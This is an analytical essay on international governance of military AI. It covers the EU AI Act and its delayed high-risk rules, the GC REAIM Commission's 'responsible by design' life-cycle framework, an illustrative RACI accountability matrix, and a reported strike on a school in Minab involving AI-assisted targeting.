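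The exercise is useful because a general promise of "human control" covers both nuclear systems without specifying what either requires. But the tiers would not account for one of the main dangers to strategic stability. A surveillance system that reliably finds an opponent's missile submarines might pass every high-risk test and still make nuclear war more likely, because the opponent could no longer count on its ability to retaliate. The Act deals mainly with harm to people's safety and rights, so a military version would need a separate category for harm to the balance between states.

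### Can a European civilian law be a model?

The obvious objection is that the Act excludes systems developed exclusively for military purposes. It also comes from a union with a common parliament, courts and regulators, and the world's armed forces share no such institutions.

Romansky replies that the exclusion doesn't fully separate military from civilian AI, because the Act applies to a military system that a company adapts for civilian use. She asks other governments to learn from the Act's approach to risk, but doesn't ask them to adopt anything as comprehensive. She answers the objection that consensus on military oversight is unrealistic by noting that EU members reached agreement despite wide differences in military strength and security concerns. She recommends developing oversight gradually across several forums.

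The first part of this reply is persuasive, at least for products that both armies and civilians buy, but the second is less so. EU members had accepted common lawmaking long before they negotiated the Act, and the Council could adopt it by qualified majority, whereas any state can block a decision in the GGE. The biggest problem for Romansky's argument is that these governments kept defence out of the law. If 27 closely connected states would not regulate military AI together, their agreement on civilian AI is weak evidence that the United States, China and Russia could do so.

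The Act is also legally binding, and a company that ignores it risks fines and losing access to the European market. By contrast, Romansky said in a February 2025 interview with Militär Aktuell that she and her colleagues set standards and principles as guidelines, "not in the form of hard regulations". Governments can copy the Act's categories into a voluntary text, but that text would lack the penalties that give companies a reason to take the categories seriously.

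### The delay to the high-risk rules

Romansky expected the Act to apply in full by 2026, but the EU amended it with the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment to 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

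The EU has kept the AI Act in place. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that general application still began in August 2026. The Omnibus also added new prohibitions and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The four tiers and the record of consultation remain just as useful to diplomats, but the delay means that governments meeting in Nairobi in April 2027 will have no experience to draw on with the high-risk duties, the part most relevant to the military. They will be able to copy the rules on data and human oversight, but not learn from how those rules have worked.

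It also weakens Romansky's claim that the Act can build confidence by letting developers know in advance which rules they will face. A change that takes effect six days before a deadline is a poor example of that predictability, even though the EU's ministers and Parliament had adopted the text in June. Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU's AI Power Play*, published in the same month as Romansky's paper, that the EU's turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility as a setter of norms.

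In fairness to the EU, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that one stated purpose of the Omnibus was to fix acknowledged problems in implementation. Romansky advises governments not to rush and to adjust rules as they learn, so one postponement is compatible with her approach. But a reluctant defence ministry can now easily argue that if Europe needs more time to regulate hiring software, rules for targeting software can wait too.

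### What Europe could do

Romansky wants the EU and its small and middle powers to help lead the international talks. She cites the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, for which Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa built a coalition despite resistance from major military powers. In a survey she quotes, 73.2 per cent of stakeholders thought the EU was willing to form a coalition to regulate military AI, but only 50.8 per cent thought it was able to.

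Part of the problem is internal to the EU. The European Parliament and Austria have supported a total ban on LAWS, while France stresses AI's importance for strategic autonomy. Member states can also invoke national security to exempt themselves from common rules. Romansky therefore urges the EU to bring its civilian and military policies closer together, and warns that it will otherwise lose credibility abroad.

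The mine treaty is an imperfect precedent. It could save lives wherever governments cleared their minefields, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, but a confidence-building measure between rivals works only if both take part. European governments can draft texts, host meetings and try out measures among themselves, and have done much of this through REAIM, but they cannot reduce mistrust between Washington and Beijing on the two countries' behalf.

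Romansky, Teer and Plantenga studied how to keep European AI out of China's military development, to advise European policymakers on controlling technology transfer to China. The Dutch Ministry of Defence commissioned the work, and HCSS published it in January 2025. According to Datenna's *Protecting European AI-Related Innovations* (2025), HCSS investigated the technologies that support military AI, while Datenna, a data company, analysed China's industrial and academic landscape using records on more than 45 million Chinese entities.

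The concern is reasonable. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that many joint European–Chinese AI research projects had military or surveillance applications, including target tracking. But the concern complicates the case for openness. A European ministry that wants to compare testing methods with Chinese officers would have to decide which details would help both sides avoid accidents and which would help China build better weapons.

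## Responsibility across the life of a system, and the Global Commission

Two defence ministries can compare how they test military AI only if each knows who does its own testing and who is responsible for a system that passes and then fails. Sweijs and Romansky found in 2024 that international texts endorse responsibility without dividing it among the people involved. The Commission took on that task by following a system from the first plan to retirement.

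### Who sat on the Commission and how it worked

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Commission at the 2023 summit for an initial two years, to connect the many communities working on military AI, according to HCSS. Its members first met in Washington in July 2024, and later in East Asia, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and The Hague. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the Commission. The other 17 commissioners were mostly academics, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven and Michael Horowitz, who has proposed the Autonomous Incidents Agreement. A group of 31 experts advised the Commission.

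HCSS supplied a secretariat of three, with Michel Rademaker as head, Tim Sweijs as scientific adviser and Romansky as project coordinator. GC REAIM's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), also names her as penholder, the person who keeps the draft and works in other people's changes, so she probably shaped much of the wording. But five commissioners formed the drafting committee, and a disclaimer makes the Chair and Commissioners solely responsible for the report's views, so the report shouldn't be taken as a statement of her own.

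Outsiders commented on the draft in two rounds in 2025. They included the International Committee of the Red Cross and ministries from Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. All six countries have hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit. No ministry from the United States, China or Russia is on the list.

The advisory group also wrote 19 policy notes with funding from the British foreign ministry. The experts chose their own topics, and the notes do not represent the Commission's views. In one note, *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) criticize governments for acknowledging how technical the subject is but consistently leaving out how they will implement any rules. They also find that UN bodies rarely show how far the outside submissions they invite affect the result.

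GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, sent in 2025 for a report by the UN Secretary-General, makes no concrete proposals because the Commission's members were still debating them. Its most useful point is that autonomy means reducing the human role at the moment of action, so keeping people responsible may depend on the decisions they make earlier in a system's life.

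### What "responsible by design" means

GC REAIM's final report builds on that point with the idea of "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and into the institutions that use it. Responsibility can be forward-looking, as a duty to see that something is done, or backward-looking, as a duty to explain, compensate or take the blame. A tester has the first kind before a system enters service and may have the second after it fails.

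The Commission takes its nine stages from a framework by the IEEE Standards Association, part of a professional body for engineers. It accepts that the stages may overlap or come in a different order.

| Stage | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Before development | Define the purpose and limits; weigh political, ethical and legal trade-offs |
| Research and development | Check the data; build and test the system; carry out legal reviews |
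| Procurement | Confirm that the system and its data meet operational needs; test again |
| Testing | Verify over several rounds that it does what its users intend |
| Human preparation | Train political leaders, commanders and users |
| Political and strategic preparation | Make sure leaders understand how the system could fail |
| Operational command | Decide on its use; maintain it and watch for declining performance |
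| Tactical use | Make sure units know its limits and monitor it |
| Review, reuse or retirement | Learn from its use, then keep, change or decommission it |

Some work continues through all nine. The Commission wants a formal map of who does what, so that nobody can assume a task belonged to someone else. It wants audit trails that record training data, model settings, software updates, outputs and the points where people intervened. Testing should be as rigorous as for other safety-critical systems, and more frequent for a system that keeps learning after deployment.

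Starting early matters because a soldier who receives a flawed system may be unable to repair it or even notice the flaw. For example, a system trained on few images of civilian lorries might mislabel one. The developer could have added more images, but an officer looking at the wrong label at night can only decide whether to believe it.

One of the Commission's three guiding principles seems to conflict with this. It says engineers must design systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Elsewhere the Commission describes responsibility as distributed or shared among everyone involved. The two are compatible if the operator is responsible for the decision and others are responsible for what they gave the operator to make it with. But a ministry could quote the principle alone to blame the last person in the chain, which the life-cycle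 approach should prevent.

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its forces do, with or without AI. Individuals can be prosecuted for war crimes, but a court must establish their state of mind. Commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates they failed to control, and GC REAIM warns against stretching that doctrine to cover machines. But international law imposes no direct liability on companies, so the party that knows most about a model may have the weakest international duties. Contracts and procurement rules therefore have to establish much of a company's responsibility.

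### What the Commission recommends

In its core recommendations, the Commission asks states first to turn legal and ethical principles into detailed guidance, including on which uses are unlawful, and then to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life cycle. Internationally, it wants a permanent dialogue among governments, companies and civil society, starting from a yearly REAIM meeting, and a network of experts to collect good practice and records of incidents.

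It also recommends that states agree "at a legally binding level" that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The explanation weakens this recommendation by letting states choose between an international agreement and national policy declarations, which a later government could withdraw. A footnote lists Russia among the five nuclear powers that have made such a commitment, but the two documents it cites cover only the other four.

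The Commission also supports a proposal for a binding agreement to prevent incidents with military AI. Horowitz, whose idea this is, sat on the drafting committee, so the Commission's support is not independent confirmation of it.

The guidance for armed forces is more concrete. They should record what a commander intends to use a system for, revise their rules of engagement, and document which uses are prohibited. Systems should alert operators to unexpected situations that threaten civilians or other protected people. Operators need a secure way to report misuse or malfunction, and after operations, reviewers should study how the systems performed.

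Companies should work with the eventual users from early in development and let employees raise ethical concerns. Makers of general-purpose AI should also create ways to track whether someone has adapted their product for military use. This is difficult because a firm that releases a model for download has little control over where copies go.

Much of this is ordinary good management, and the Commission often says that armed forces already do similar things for equipment without AI. This overlap makes the advice easier to adopt, but it could also let a ministry relabel existing procedures as responsible AI.

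### Romansky on predictability and human users

Romansky's own statements are shorter and focus on whether people can rely on and understand a system. In a 2025 interview with Militär Aktuell, she said that responsible AI must reliably perform certain tasks, and that using a system that is too unpredictable could violate international humanitarian law. She mentioned the view that some systems are inherently illegal for this reason, but treated it as a central question without endorsing it.

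She gave no threshold for "too unpredictable", and a single one would probably not work. It may be tolerable for a route planner to occasionally pick a slow road, but not for a targeting aid to occasionally pick a school as a target. A model may also be predictable in the conditions where engineers tested it and erratic elsewhere, so the judgement has to cover how the model is used as well as the software itself.

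In the same interview, she described a kind of pyramid in which AI agents manage more specialised systems. People can check the agents' results or leave the supervision to AI systems higher up. Leaving it to AI would make responsibility much harder to trace, because an investigator would have to reconstruct what one system passed to another before any person saw the result.

Romansky argues in her 2025 paper that operators must understand a system well enough before they can be held accountable under international law. According to HCSS, she said in a talk at Utrecht University on 9 February 2026 that the obstacles to responsible use are both technical and human, and that institutions need safeguards so that users can work well with complex systems. She also said that armed forces want AI because it speeds up every step from observation to action.

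Those two points are in tension, since understanding takes time. GC REAIM describes what can go wrong when users lack that understanding. Automation bias can lead them to accept a recommendation despite evidence against it. Through anchoring, a first estimate of casualties can influence their judgement even after better data arrive. Officers who rely on AI for years may also lose the ability to weigh civilian harm without it. The Commission adds that there is little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces harm to civilians. Its UN submission, a few months earlier, had listed better targeting as a possible benefit.

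Romansky has also appeared on podcasts to discuss the Commission's work. Assaad interviewed her in *Responsible by design* about human-centred design and the difficulty of reaching consensus among people from different fields. Assaad had sat on the advisory group and reviewed drafts of the report, so the interview was more a conversation between colleagues than a test of the argument. HCSS also lists Romansky as a guest on two episodes of a UN series on military AI, one of which covered verification, which she had left out of her 2025 paper.

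### Dividing the work with a RACI matrix

The Commission asked for a map of roles but did not fill one in. The day before the 2026 summit, HCSS and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) held a workshop on drawing one with a RACI matrix, a common management tool (HCSS, 2026). For each task, the matrix shows who is responsible for doing the work, who is accountable for the result, who must be consulted beforehand and who needs to be informed. Managers usually allow only one accountable party per task, so that two parties cannot blame each other.

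Participants discussed how accountability moves between parties over the stages of a system's life and where oversight might fail. HCSS says the session produced "valuable insights" but does not describe them.

The matrix below is this reference's own example, not one from the workshop. It covers an imaginary targeting aid that searches images and intelligence records and recommends targets. R, A, C and I stand for the four roles, and a dash means no role.

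| Task | Supplier | Ministry | Test unit | Intelligence staff | Strike commander | Legal adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set permitted uses | C | A, R | C | C | C | C |
| Build and document the model | A, R | C | I | C | – | C |
| Test and approve it | C | A | R | C | I | C |
| Train its users | R | A | C | I | I | C |
| Keep target records current | I | I | – | A, R | I | – |
| Check and approve a strike | – | – | – | R | A | C |
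| Investigate an error | C | A | R | C | C | C |

Filling in the table reveals problems that are easy to miss when people speak only of "human responsibility". The commander is accountable for the strike but only informed about the records behind it. Unless the intelligence staff say how old a record is, the commander may approve a target without knowing what to question. In the last row, the ministry that approved the system is also accountable for investigating it, and may not want to find that its own tests were poor.

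A matrix does not determine legal guilt, and it cannot give people the time or authority to do their jobs. A commander whom the matrix lists as accountable, but who has only ten seconds to decide, is accountable in name only.

### The school in Minab

A strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the 2026 war on Iran shows how much depends on these handovers. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

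The Commission finished its work five months before the war began. The analysis that follows is neither the Commission's nor Romansky's, and it can only show where investigators should look.

Palantir's statement and the press reports could both be correct. Software can work as its makers intended and still turn an old record into a confident recommendation. Investigators would then have to find out whether the ministry's requirements called for a system that shows the age of its sources and checks targets against a current list of schools and hospitals. If they did not, the officials who wrote the specification are responsible for the omission. If they did and a required feature was missing or hard to see, the supplier and the testers who accepted the product have to explain why.

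A test with current, accurate records would be poor evidence of how the system performs with outdated ones. If nobody tested it on a building whose use had changed, the people who approved it for wartime targeting share responsibility for not knowing how it would handle that case.

Over-reliance on a system depends on training and workload as well as on the officer using it. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war, an average of over 40 an hour. Several teams can work in parallel, so this average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But if senior commanders set a pace that left no time to check targets, much of the responsibility lies with them.

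The ignored warnings matter most for individual blame, which depends heavily on whether a person read a warning and went ahead or never received it. Investigators would need to know who sent each warning, who saw it and who had the power to stop the strike. The audit trails that the Commission recommends would be most valuable for establishing these facts.

They might also clarify what part AI played. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. A supplier has to be able to find out whether its model contributed to a disaster before it can correct the model.

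The life-cycle approach partly passes this test. It directs attention to the specification, the records and the tempo, which an inquiry into one officer's decision could miss. However, outdated intelligence has led to strikes on the wrong buildings even when no AI was involved, so better rules for AI would not remove the whole danger. And if every stage carries some responsibility, each party can describe its own share as minor. State responsibility guards against this, but it is hard to enforce when the state keeps its findings secret.

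### How much influence the Commission had

In May 2025, while she was still coordinating the Commission, Romansky wrote that it did not involve industry or "experts from key state actors", and that in 2024 it had stayed mostly separate from the REAIM process, which limited its immediate impact.

The remark about experts is puzzling if it refers to nationality, because the commissioners included several Americans and Yi Zeng, an AI researcher from Beijing. She may have meant people who could speak for their governments. The absence of industry is clearer, and it matters because the report's recommendations would require so much of companies.

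The Commission's own account of its link with the summits differs from Romansky's. In its UN submission, GC REAIM said it had "worked closely" with the Seoul summit and contributed to the Blueprint for Action. In its final report, it said only that commissioners and experts took part in the summit and exchanged knowledge there. Both versions may be true, since individual members can help with a text while the Commission as a body stays outside the negotiations.

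In 2026, five commissioners presented the report in A Coruña, and the outcome document mentions it. HCSS, which helped run the project, says this demonstrates the Commission's "direct contribution to advancing policy action".

In the fourth paragraph of the Pathways to Action, the governments "take note" of the report and its recommendations, singling out responsibility by design, risk-based governance and the need for oversight throughout the life cycle. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document signals neither approval nor disapproval. The citation shows that the drafters knew the report and thought it worth naming, but not that any government accepted the recommendations or that any armed force changed its practices.

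A few paragraphs later, there is better evidence of influence. REAIM invites participants to develop a "responsible by design" approach from planning to decommissioning, which is close to the title and central idea of the Commission's report. The passages on audit trails, incident reporting and reviews after operations also match the Commission's advice. Spanish ministries had commented on the Commission's draft before Spain hosted the summit, so its ideas could easily have reached the summit's text. But the Commission had drawn on earlier work by engineers, the British defence ministry and others, and the summit's drafters could have used the same sources.

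Governments were more selective about the harder proposals. The Pathways leaves out both nuclear weapons and a binding incidents agreement. The Commission told armed forces to conduct risk assessments, while governments asked them in the summit text to "consider" doing so. The UN's plan for talks in 2027 and 2028 partly meets the Commission's call for a permanent dialogue, though there is no evidence that the Commission's report caused the decision.

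Its reach among governments was also narrow. HCSS names seven states whose representatives contributed to the Commission's closed roundtable at the summit: Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Kingdom. All seven are on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of endorsers. These governments can still learn much from one another about testing and accountability, and their armed forces are the most likely to try a role map like the one above. The Commission has closed, so someone else will have to find out whether they do.
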